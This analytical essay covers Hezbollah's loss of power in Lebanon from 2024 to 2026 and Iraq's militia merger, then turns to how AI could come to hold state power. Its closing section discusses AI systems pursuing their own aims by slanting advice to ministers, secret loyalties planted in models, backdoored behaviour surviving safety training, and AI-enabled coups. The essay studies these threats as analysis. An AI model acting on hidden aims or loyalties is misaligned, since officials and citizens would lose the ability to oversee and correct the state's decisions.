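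The merger was probably only one cause of the war. Burhan's army had its own businesses and political power to protect from civilians, and the two commanders might have fought over who would rule Sudan even without a merger timetable. Such a war is less likely in Iraq because the PMF has many competing leaders, the prime minister is a civilian with no army of his own to defend, and Iran has so far preferred to calm these disputes.

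Like the Sudanese deadline, Zaidi's deadline of June 2027 sets a date before the parties have agreed who will command. His proposal to admit fighters individually improves on the 2016 law, which admitted whole brigades, but it will achieve little if the fighters are then posted back to brigades run by their old factions. The clearest sign of progress would be if a prime minister could replace one of Kata'ib Hezbollah's brigade commanders with an officer from outside the group and the brigade obeyed the new commander.

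## How Lebanon began to take the permission back, 2024 to 2026

Iraq gave its militias a legal place in the armed forces, but Lebanon's present government has withdrawn the approval that earlier cabinets gave to Hezbollah's weapons. It left the resistance formula out of its programme in February 2025, ordered disarmament that August and banned the movement's military activities in March 2026. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah before this began. The government has found these decisions much harder to carry out than to make, and in December 2026 Hezbollah still had an army, two ministers and most of its followers.

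### The war of 2024 and the fall of Assad

The fighting that Hezbollah began in October 2023 stayed close to the border for most of a year. On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of the movement's pagers and walkie-talkies blew up. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them before Hezbollah bought them. The blasts killed dozens of people and wounded about 3,000. Israel began bombing much of the country on 23 September and killed Hassan Nasrallah in Beirut's southern suburbs four days later. Early in October its troops crossed the border, and an air strike killed Hashem Safieddine, the man most likely to succeed Nasrallah. Naim Qassem took over as leader at the end of the month.

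A ceasefire took effect on 27 November. It limited weapons in Lebanon to the official security agencies and gave Israel until 26 January to withdraw. Israel refused to leave on time, the deadline moved to 18 February, and Israeli troops then stayed at five posts inside Lebanon. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported near-daily Israeli attacks on the south even after the truce.

Eleven days after the ceasefire began, Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria. Hezbollah had fought for years to keep him in power, partly to protect its supply of Iranian weapons. Qassem admitted the same month that the supply route through Syria was lost for the time being. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, came from the side Hezbollah had fought, and in March 2026 he publicly backed its disarmament.

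### A cabinet without the resistance formula

Lebanon had been without a president since October 2022. Hezbollah's side had lost its parliamentary majority that year, but it could still block the election of a president, and it held out for its own candidate, Suleiman Frangieh. He withdrew in January 2025. When parliament voted on 9 January, Joseph Aoun, the army commander, got 71 votes in the first ballot, short of the two-thirds majority he needed, because Hezbollah's and Amal's deputies cast blank ballots. Their representatives met Aoun during a break, and he won the second ballot with 99 votes. Aoun had still needed the two parties' support, but they could no longer wait for a candidate of their own.

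A few days later, 84 deputies chose Nawaf Salam, then president of the International Court of Justice, as prime minister. Hezbollah and Amal named nobody. Salam's cabinet left the resistance formula out of its ministerial statement and committed the state to extending its authority over the whole country using only its own forces. Hezbollah's deputies still voted confidence in the cabinet that February. They may have expected the promise to go unfulfilled, as similar promises had since Taif.

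### Disarmament on paper and south of the Litani

On 5 August 2025 the cabinet told the army to draw up a plan for bringing all weapons under state control by the end of the year. Two days later it approved the aims of a proposal from the American envoy Tom Barrack, including an end to Hezbollah's armed presence everywhere in Lebanon. According to TRT World, the proposal had four phases. In the first, Lebanon would commit to full disarmament by 31 December 2025. In the second, it would start disarmament within 60 days, while Israel began to withdraw and released Lebanese prisoners. The third phase combined a further Israeli withdrawal with money for reconstruction. In the fourth, Hezbollah's remaining heavy weapons would be removed.

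Hezbollah called the decision a "grave sin" and said it would treat it as nonexistent. The Shia ministers walked out on 7 August, and again on 5 September, when the army commander, Rodolphe Haykal, came to present his plan. The remaining ministers "welcomed" the plan and kept its details secret. They set no public deadline for completing the whole plan and asked the army for monthly reports. That wording let the government tell Washington it had a plan and tell Hezbollah it had not ordered soldiers into the southern suburbs.

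The plan began with the strip between the Israeli border and the Litani river, about 30 kilometres deep. On 8 January 2026 the army announced that it had effective control there, except in the places Israel occupied. The Bulgarian outlet Eurocom reported that in February the government gave the army an extendable four months for a second phase north of the river. When the original deadline passed, the army had claimed success only in this strip, where Resolution 1701 had forbidden Hezbollah to keep weapons since 2006.

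Events soon cast doubt on the claim. Long War Journal's *The Israel-Lebanon framework agreement explained* (2026) notes that Hezbollah was fighting south of the Litani again after 2 March. It also says that the Israeli army later reported a 200-metre underground site at Majdal Zoun, and that Israel had accused Lebanese officers of arranging with Hezbollah to document sites the group had already left. The outlet is hawkish and the Israeli army is a party to the conflict, so the accusation of collusion needs better evidence. The fighting is harder to dismiss. Some fighters may have returned from north of the river after January, but an army with effective control should have been able to stop many of them.

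### The ban of March 2026 and the postponed election

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hezbollah fired rockets into northern Israel on 2 March. Within hours the Lebanese cabinet, led by Salam, banned all of the movement's military and security activities and required it to hand its weapons to the state. After Hezbollah's raid in 2006, Fouad Siniora's government had only disowned the attack.

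The ban did not stop the war. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily and invaded again, and its troops advanced more than ten kilometres. By late June, Lebanese officials had counted over 4,000 dead, 12,000 wounded and a million displaced (Ozkan, 2026, *Key points in US-mediated framework between Israel, Lebanon*). Aoun said on 9 March that whoever had launched the rockets wanted the Lebanese state to collapse for the sake of Iran's calculations. He offered direct negotiations with Israel and asked for equipment so that the army could disarm Hezbollah.

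On the same day, parliament postponed the election due in May 2026 by two years. The vote was 76 to 41, with four abstentions, and Hezbollah's 13 deputies voted for the delay, according to Lebanese press reports cited in Yeniçağ's *Lübnan'da seçimlere savaş engeli*. The Lebanese Forces, now the largest Christian party opposed to Hezbollah, had proposed a six-month delay. Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years* reported that their leader, Samir Geagea, accused other parties of clinging to power.

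War was a good reason not to hold an election in May, but it hardly justified a two-year delay. According to a diplomatic source who spoke to AFP, Hezbollah's opponents were already seeking a postponement before the fighting, with American encouragement, while Hezbollah wanted the vote so that it could reassert its political position (Space War's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026)). Perhaps the opponents doubted that many Shia voters would abandon Hezbollah over its military losses. The parliament elected in 2022 will now sit until 2028.

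### The framework of June 2026

A ten-day truce began on 16 April, and talks on 2 and 3 June led to a second ceasefire. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement* (2026), the second ceasefire depended on Hezbollah ceasing fire completely, though Hezbollah took no part in the talks. On 26 June, Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a 14-point framework in Washington. In it, Israel and Lebanon declare their intent to end the state of war between them, and Lebanon commits to disarming every armed group on its territory.

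In an agreement with Israel, Lebanon now affirms that only its own security forces are responsible for national defence, and rejects any use of force on its behalf without explicit authorization. This is the opposite of the assurance its envoy gave the Security Council in 2004, when he said that Lebanon had no militias, only a national resistance.

The security annex starts with pilot zones, one south of the Litani and one north of it. In the southern zone, the Lebanese army clears out weapons and military sites, and a third party acceptable to Israel and Lebanon verifies the work. The army then takes sole charge, and reconstruction can begin. Israel withdraws in stages as the army completes this process, and American aid to the army depends on verified progress. The annex requires "highly qualified" Lebanese troops without defining the term, so the two countries can easily disagree over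 whether a unit qualifies.

Hezbollah rejected the framework and warned that enforcing it could lead to civil war. Amal called it unbalanced and promised to obstruct it "in its current form". Hürriyet Daily News' *Lebanon, Israel and US sign trilateral framework pact* (2026) reported that Qassem said Israel had to leave first and without conditions, while Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel would stay until Hezbollah gave up its weapons. The pilot zones are a sensible answer to this deadlock because neither side has to give up everything at once. But they depend on Lebanese soldiers confronting Hezbollah, which the army has avoided for decades. The army says it lacks the capacity. According to Long War Journal, it mainly lacks the will, because many Lebanese would not accept a fight with Hezbollah as legitimate. Both are probably true, and more equipment would help only with capacity.

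In the autumn Israeli troops still occupied parts of the south, and Hezbollah was still attacking them with drones guided by fibre-optic cable. The Security Council decided in August 2025 that the mandate of the UN force, which has watched the border area since 1978, would end on 31 December 2026, and gave the force a year to withdraw. In November Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, discussed with Aoun what should replace it, and urged Hezbollah to disarm voluntarily (Arab News, *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’ as Lebanon weighs security*, 2026). The peacekeepers never disarmed Hezbollah, but they reported violations by both sides. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to check what the Lebanese army or the Israeli army says about the south.

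### The truck at Dahr al-Baidar

On 5 October 2026 the police stopped a truck at Dahr al-Baidar, a mountain pass on the highway from the Bekaa valley to Beirut. Judicial officials told the Associated Press that the truck held 780 kilograms of explosives, including 250 kilograms each of TNT and the plastic explosive C4 (The Times of Israel, *Lebanon vows probe after security forces seize truck packed with explosives*). Other reports put the amount at half a tonne, probably counting only the TNT and C4.

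The police arrested the driver, Ali al-Kurdi, and his companion, Haitham Amhaz. Both men said they had collected the load near Baalbek from someone called Sajed and were to deliver it to someone called Zoulfikar in the southern suburbs. They said nobody had told them what it was for. Hezbollah at first declined to comment. Then one of its deputies, Hassan Fadlallah, said the explosives belonged to the resistance, were meant for use against Israeli forces, and should be returned. Qassem called the men's work legitimate.

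That explanation might well have closed the case under the cabinets of 2008 and 2009, but after the ban of March 2026 it was close to an admission of guilt. On 30 October a military prosecutor, Claude Ghanem, charged 13 people, most of them still at large. The main charges include forming a group to undermine the state's authority, supplying armed groups, and violating measures the state had taken to stay neutral in the war (Abou Zeid, 2026, *Dahr al-Baidar explosives case takes new turn as 13 face charges*). The penalties go up to ten years of hard labour. None of the 13 is a political official of Hezbollah, although its deputies had publicly claimed the cargo.

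According to *From Baalbek to Beirut* (Wehbe, 2026), a lawyer has asked the State Council, Lebanon's highest administrative court, to annul the ban of 2 March, and the defence cited this appeal when it asked for a delay. If the appeal succeeded, the charge of breaking the government's measures would be much weaker, though the charges under the ordinary arms law would presumably stand.

The justice minister, Adel Nassar, wanted to move the case to the Judicial Council, a special court whose verdicts are final. The French authorities set it up in 1923 after a series of sectarian killings, according to *Lebanon’s Judicial Council* (Andraos, 2026). Hezbollah reportedly has more influence in the Military Court and feared that one transfer would lead to others, according to Houssari in *Hezbollah’s Mobilization Fails To Stop Government Sending Explosives Case To Judicial Council*. But a referral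 does not guarantee a quick trial. The Beirut port explosion is also a Judicial Council case, and after six years it has no indictment.

When the cabinet first discussed the referral, on 22 October, Aoun and Salam accepted the idea but thought it too early. Sources told LBCI that Nassar's draft seemed to refer Hezbollah as a whole (Abou Zeid (2026), in *Dahr al-Baidar explosives case sparks Cabinet dispute over Judicial Council referral*). The Shia ministers had come with guarantees against a surprise vote. The cabinet postponed the matter, and this time the Lebanese Forces ministers walked out. The government was also under American pressure. Marco Rubio had phoned Aoun in mid-October and urged him to hold accountable those who had ordered and paid for the shipment.

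On 1 December the cabinet referred the case and anyone the investigation finds to be involved. That wording names no organization but allows charges against more senior people. Accounts differ on whether the ministers voted. Hezbollah's two ministers, Rakan Nassereddine and Mohammad Haidar, stated their objections and left, while Amal's two stayed.

Hezbollah had called its supporters to a rally in the southern suburbs before the session, its first call to protest against the government since the disarmament decision of 2025. Security agencies put the crowd at no more than 200, AFP at hundreds, and the Associated Press at thousands. Nabih Berri intervened to disperse it. Other supporters then blocked roads with trucks and burning tyres until the army reopened them. A car struck and killed a soldier, Sergeant Wissam Ali, and Salam condemned a "criminal act". According to Ya Libnan's *Can Lebanon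 now disarm Hezbollah after the shift in balance of power* (2026), a security official later said the driver was wanted in an unrelated case and was fleeing a checkpoint, so the death may have had little to do with the protest.

In its statement that evening, Hezbollah called the referral a betrayal and said the government was pushing Lebanon towards an "internal explosion". It ended by promising that Lebanon would stay free through "its people, its army and its resistance", words that ministers used to write into the government's programme.

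Supporters on motorcycles blocked more roads the next evening, and some threw stones and firecrackers at security forces near the prime minister's office. On 3 December sources in Amal told a television channel that their party would not join Hezbollah's demonstrations, out of concern for civil peace (Ya Libnan's *Amal Movement distances itself from Hezbollah’s protests* (2026)). That night Lebanon24 reported that Hezbollah was escalating with a "Friday of anger" on 4 December, and that former prime ministers had condemned the attacks on state institutions.

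In May 2008 an earlier cabinet also acted against part of Hezbollah's security apparatus. Within days Hezbollah's fighters held West Beirut, and the ministers gave in the following week. This time, in the first days of December 2026, Hezbollah sent out motorcycles, and the cabinet did not reverse its decision.

### What gave way first

Hezbollah's power had several supports, and they weakened at different times.

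| Support | First clear break | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms and command | September 2024 | Enough for three months of war in 2026 and for drone attacks since |
| Supply route | December 2024 | Stocks in Lebanon and whatever smugglers can bring in |
| Veto | January to August 2025 | Two ministers of its own, and Berri as speaker |
| Money | Partial, from July 2025 | Iranian funds and a lender that is still open |
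| Constituency | None so far | 13 deputies, town councils and most of Shia opinion |

Hezbollah's military losses probably made its later political losses possible. Its side lost its majority in 2022, while Hezbollah's army was intact, and still kept the presidency vacant for two more years. It gave way within six weeks of the 2024 ceasefire. A senior Lebanese official told Arab News that the government's recent decisions would have been impossible without the change in the balance of power and outside pressure. He also said that new appointments in the army and the security agencies had reduced Hezbollah's influence there. He spoke anonymously and was defending his own government, but his account is more credible because an official in that position would normally prefer to credit the government's courage.

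Hezbollah's armed power gave way in stages. It lost its commanders and its ability to deter Israel from a large war well before it lost the ability to fight one. It also seems less able to intimidate other Lebanese, though nobody has tested this by sending the army to search Beirut's southern suburbs.

Hezbollah's most durable support has been its Shia constituency. Before the 2024 escalation, the survey network Arab Barometer found that only 30 percent of Lebanese had much trust in Hezbollah, but 85 percent of Shia did. Gallup found in 2025 that 79 percent of Lebanese thought only the army should have weapons, while about two-thirds of Shia disagreed. The wording of the question matters, though. When a research centre linked to Hezbollah asked that same year about giving up the weapons *without a national defence strategy*, 58 percent were against it. Many Lebanese evidently want the state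 to have a monopoly of force and also want protection from Israel.

The local elections of May 2025 also suggest Shia support for Hezbollah. Lists backed by Hezbollah and Amal won most of the Shia towns in the south and the Bekaa, many of them without an opponent. The uncontested wins are weak evidence of enthusiasm, since rivals may have stayed away out of fear or to keep the community united during Israeli attacks. These polls and elections also came before the war of 2026, which displaced much of the same population again. A small crowd at the rally of 1 December might be a sign of fatigue, but the crowd was not small if the highest estimate is right.

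### Hezbollah's objections

Qassem says he will discuss a defence strategy but will accept no timetable for disarmament while Israel occupies Lebanese land and attacks it. Israel's conduct has strengthened his argument. It missed its own deadline for leaving in 2025, kept five posts and continued bombing, which disappointed Lebanese who had hoped a ceasefire would bring a withdrawal. A government that disarms the country's strongest force under these conditions takes a real risk.

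The objection would be stronger if the weapons had kept Israel out, but Israel now holds much more of Lebanon than it did before Hezbollah opened its front in October 2023. Hezbollah could answer that Israel would have taken more from an unarmed country, and nobody can prove otherwise. But when Israel withdrew in 2000, Hezbollah found a new reason to keep its arms, which makes it hard to believe that another withdrawal would persuade it to disarm.

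The other complaint is about consent. Hussein al-Hajj Hassan, a deputy and former agriculture minister, said that the Dahr al-Baidar charges violated the National Pact, the unwritten power-sharing agreement of 1943 (Perspectives Med's *Les explosifs de Dahr al-Baïdar agitent le Liban*). The constitution's preamble does deny legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the pact of coexistence. All the Shia ministers left the cabinet meeting in September 2025, and most Shia seem to have opposed what the remaining ministers then decided.

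This complaint is weak as a legal argument. Hezbollah's own deputies voted confidence in a cabinet that promised to rely only on the state's forces, and its ministers have stayed in that cabinet. In December 2026 the two Amal ministers remained in the room, so some Shia ministers were present when the cabinet acted. Hezbollah never asked the other communities for their consent before it went to war in 2006, 2012, 2023 or 2026. The complaint is stronger as a warning, because soldiers who search homes in the southern suburbs will need some cooperation from residents.

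### Khatib's forecast

Hezbollah has lost its veto, its official endorsement and its immunity from prosecution for moving explosives, although Lebanon's political system has lasted. The cabinet still divides its seats by sect, Berri is still speaker, and the parties still trade ministries. Khatib argued in 2021 that Hezbollah's hold on the state could not be reversed while this system lasted, but her forecast was wrong about the hold it had then.

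Khatib's claim was wrong mainly because of a force from outside the system. No Lebanese party or protest movement broke Hezbollah's position, and Khatib's reasons for expecting this still look sound. AlMarzooqi (2026) made a similar claim in *Lebanon held hostage*, arguing during the spring war that Lebanon's consensual system effectively let Hezbollah block any decision against its military agenda. This was less excusable because the cabinet had already banned that agenda.

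Power-sharing helped the government in one respect. Amal has its own claim to represent the Shia, so its ministers could give a decision against Hezbollah some political cover among the Shia by staying in their seats. Berri opposed the referral but also opposed a boycott. The same arrangement gives him considerable control over how far the government can go, since the government would be in serious difficulty if he changed his mind.

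A weaker version of the forecast, that Hezbollah will recover if the political system stays and outside pressure eases, may still hold. Hezbollah has two ministries, can still win seats guaranteed to Shia, and has supporters with few other parties to turn to. This version has not been tested, because Lebanon has not had a quiet year since 2023.

### The comparison with the IRA

The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, is the best-known example of an armed movement that gave up its weapons while its political partner, Sinn Féin, prospered. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set a two-year target for disarmament. Sinn Féin's ministers took office at the end of 1999, before the IRA had surrendered any weapons. The IRA destroyed its first weapons in October 2001, and an international commission confirmed in September 2005 that it had put the rest beyond use. By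 2022 Sinn Féin was the largest party in Northern Ireland's assembly.

The slow pace of the IRA's disarmament is encouraging for Lebanon. The IRA missed its deadline by five years, and the power-sharing government collapsed more than once in the meantime. The process still worked, even though official verification was imperfect. A British government assessment in 2015 found that the IRA's structures still existed in a much reduced form and that it had kept access to some weapons, but that it was committed to peaceful politics.

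Sinn Féin, though, had much to gain. It got a share of executive power for the first time, the release of IRA prisoners and a reform of the police, and its voters rewarded it for peace. Hezbollah has been in cabinets since 2005, so it would mostly be giving up its weapons to keep the position it already has. The IRA also had no patron with as much influence over it as Iran has over Hezbollah. And the British government, which wanted the IRA to disarm, commanded the troops that republicans wanted out of Northern Ireland, so it could reduce their numbers as the IRA disarmed. Lebanon's government cannot do the same because it does not control the Israeli army.

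## How an AI system could come to hold state power from inside

Hezbollah entered the Lebanese state with its own voters, money and fighters. An AI system has none of these, so any power it gained in a government would have to come through the officials who use it or the company that supplies it. People who warn about AI taking power often mean different situations, and some of these are better supported by evidence than others.

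### Three cases

Officials may use AI to gain power for themselves. A president might replace civil servants who object to unlawful orders with software that carries out those orders. A developer, meaning the company that trains an AI system and can change or withdraw it, may also gain power because a state has come to depend on its product. Or an AI system may pursue aims of its own through the offices it serves, perhaps by slanting the advice it gives ministers. "Aims of its own" means that the system consistently steers towards some result that neither its developer nor its users intended, whether or not it is conscious.

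The remedies differ too. Voters and courts can remove a president, and a government can change suppliers if it has alternatives. Replacing a minister would not correct an AI system whose advice was slanted in a way nobody had noticed, because the next minister would get advice from the same system.

| Case | Who holds the power | What would reveal it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use AI | A leader or ministry | AI carries out orders that human staff would have refused | Wide official use, but no known seizure of power |
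| The state depends on a developer | The company | Ministers give way because they cannot replace the product | Some dependence, and open disputes over terms of use |
| AI pursues aims of its own | No person | Decisions drift towards a result nobody chose | No known case inside a government |

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites a 2021 statement by an executive of Palantir, an American data company, that the company aimed to become the US government's "central operating system". He also argues that autonomous AI is a new kind of power that the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. But Palantir has contracts, directors and assets, so a government can use the law against it if it chooses. Whether the law can deal with the conduct of an AI system is a separate question, and we can infer little about it from a company's ambitions.

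### Losing control without a takeover

The best-known account of how people could gradually lose control of a state is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to people losing influence over institutions as AI takes over the work that made those institutions depend on them. No human or machine has to plan this. The paper's starting point is that governments look after their citizens because citizens can vote and because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey the law. Even a dictator needs people to run his police. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

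The process begins when governments adopt AI because rival states are doing so, because it costs less than human staff, and because leaders expect software to be more obedient than officials. Politicians ask the systems which laws to pass, then have them draft the laws, and eventually rely on them to explain what existing law means, though ministers still sign everything. There is good evidence that governments are adopting AI for advice and drafting, but much less evidence that politicians have stopped making the choices themselves.

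Next, the state comes to need its citizens less. If AI does much of the work in an economy, governments will collect less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

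α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, 1 − α is the share that goes to workers, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the revenue ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP when workers receive 60 percent of income, and about 18 percent when they receive 20 percent. As the workers' share approaches zero, so does the revenue. Governments could tax consumption instead, and Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models. But the state's income would then no longer depend on its people's work.

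Both papers compare this future with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other rents and are often less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is useful, but Irwin and colleagues overstate it when they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in politics. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The effect of such income seems to depend heavily on the institutions a country had before the money arrived.

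If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, they might gain some of the leverage that other taxpayers had lost, a possibility the oil comparison leaves out. Gradual disempowerment would then turn into the developer case. But the companies might just as easily pay very little, since multinationals can move their profits to countries with lower taxes.

The state's need for consent could decline in a similar way. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and governments have to consider this before giving them. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave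 fewer people able to hinder orders in this way.

At the end of this process, the people are still formally sovereign. They vote, parliament sits, and oversight boards publish reports, but the board members need other AI systems to understand what they are overseeing. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime falls and public services improve while citizens lose influence. In the extreme version, the state no longer protects even their basic freedoms. Attempts to repair one part of the system could weaken another. For example, if governments paid an income to people who had lost their wages, the state would gain economic leverage over people whose taxes it used to depend on.

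This last stage is a forecast, and the tax argument rests on theory and analogy. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, so the shift they fear has not yet appeared there. They also say nobody knows at what point human influence would be critically weakened. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services, which would at least show whether the process was under way.

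One objection is that states already support many people who do little paid work and could not fight, such as pensioners. Pensioners and their children vote, so elections can evidently protect people who have no economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections protect people only if officials and soldiers accept the result. A separate body of work, on coups, examines whether AI could remove that protection.

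### Coups with fewer people

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the group's 2025 research, examines how a few people might use AI to seize power. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Most of its scenarios involve heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies, so they belong to the first two cases.

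The most straightforward danger is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working and enough workers to keep the economy going. AI systems loyal to one person could do these jobs without objecting, and could also make strikes ineffective. The leader would not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

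A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. To a ministry, this could look just like an AI with its own aims, since the system would be working towards something the ministry had not approved. But someone would have put the loyalty there and would benefit from it, so investigators could look for that person. Forethought considers senior people at AI companies the greatest risk, because one compromised system could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build.

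The evidence for secret loyalties is experimental. Researchers have trained models to hide a behaviour until certain conditions occur, and in the best-known experiment, published by Anthropic in 2024, the behaviour survived standard safety training. These results make it reasonable to audit models before a government installs them, but they do not show that anyone has put a political loyalty into a system in use, or that a model could pursue a complicated political plan for years without being detected.

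Forethought also worries about exclusive access to advanced AI. If one company or government office had far more capable systems than anyone else, a few people there could plan, persuade and hack on a scale that their opponents could not match. Unlike the danger from replaceable staff, this one depends on a large lead over competitors. A president could do a great deal with ordinary commercial systems if they could run the tax office and the police.

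Coups of this kind also require AI that reliably does what the people in charge want, which the third case assumes is missing. A general could not trust an army of machines with unpredictable aims. Better methods of making AI obey would therefore reduce the danger from AI systems themselves but could increase the danger from the people in charge of them, unless the methods also made the systems refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends building in such refusals, buying military systems from several suppliers, and ensuring that no one person commands enough of them for a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, though some would be harder to remove than others.

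### What governments use AI for

Most official figures are counts of AI tools and are a year or more out of date. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller evaluation at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings made staff more productive.

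In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help write and review its laws. The government, which was promoting the project, set a target of producing legislation up to 70 percent faster.

Armed forces have also made AI widely available. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offered commercial chatbots to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Most of them would use it for office work. A separate directive governs weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for a weapon that selects targets without a person approving each one.

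None of these figures measures how often officials reject what an AI system proposes, or how often they could still do the job without it. Those would be better measures of control. A ministry with 200 AI tools for transcribing meetings has given up less control than a ministry with one tool that decides who receives benefits and whose decisions no official can explain or overturn.

Jukni, in *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a state can use AI extensively while companies outside its territory control the models, processors and cloud services. Trade secrecy can keep citizens, and sometimes officials, from finding out how a system works. A supplier's power also depends on how easily a government can stop using its services.

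In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. The company's ability to refuse a use the government wanted is a form of power, but the government could retaliate because Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts. A small country that had built its services around one foreign model would have been in a much weaker position.

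### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than any other government in giving an AI system a title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. By that September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to the government's description, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that it would become a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

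The president's decrees of 12 September 2025, appointing Rama, and 15 September, appointing his cabinet, were more modest. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members and that the constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers. When the avatar addressed parliament that month, Rama gave it part of his own speaking time because the decree had placed it among his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

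Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found it could not review the provisions in the abstract, because they were addressed to one person and set no general rules. It also found that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. The court therefore did not confirm that the arrangement was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

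The court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. In a passage quoted in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), it said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body to whom the law gives that power remains responsible for anything done with AI, and institutions must be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. This is a clear rule for the first case, because an official cannot blame the software. The ruling also weakens Veitch's claim that the law has no categories for such systems, since the court treated Diella as a tool and readily identified who was responsible for it.

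Diella has done little that anyone could be held accountable for. It was meant to help write terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations at each stage, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. A year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, as ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reported. The government's target date for using AI in procurement is unclear. A headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) put the start in the autumn, while Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), a government page, puts it in the autumn of the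 following year.

Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. He now says that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is a sensible retreat from the original promise, which relied on the public trusting the software.

The people around Diella have been a bigger problem than the system. AKSHI, the state agency that built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, is at the centre of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors suspect its officials of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and its director is under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this. But if the system begins assessing bids, it will be run by an agency whose officials are suspected of rigging tenders, under a prime minister with direct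 authority over it. Officials could then misuse it long before the software could plausibly have aims of its own.

The rule that an official remains responsible will also become less effective as the system makes more recommendations. An expert who reviews a few a week can examine each one, but an expert with hundreds to approve may sign almost all of them unread. A person would still be legally responsible, but the system would be making most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of gradual loss of human control.

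### Can AI talk people round?

A system that only gives advice could still influence a decision if it were unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports the strongest test of this so far, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the effects in points on the scale.

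| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

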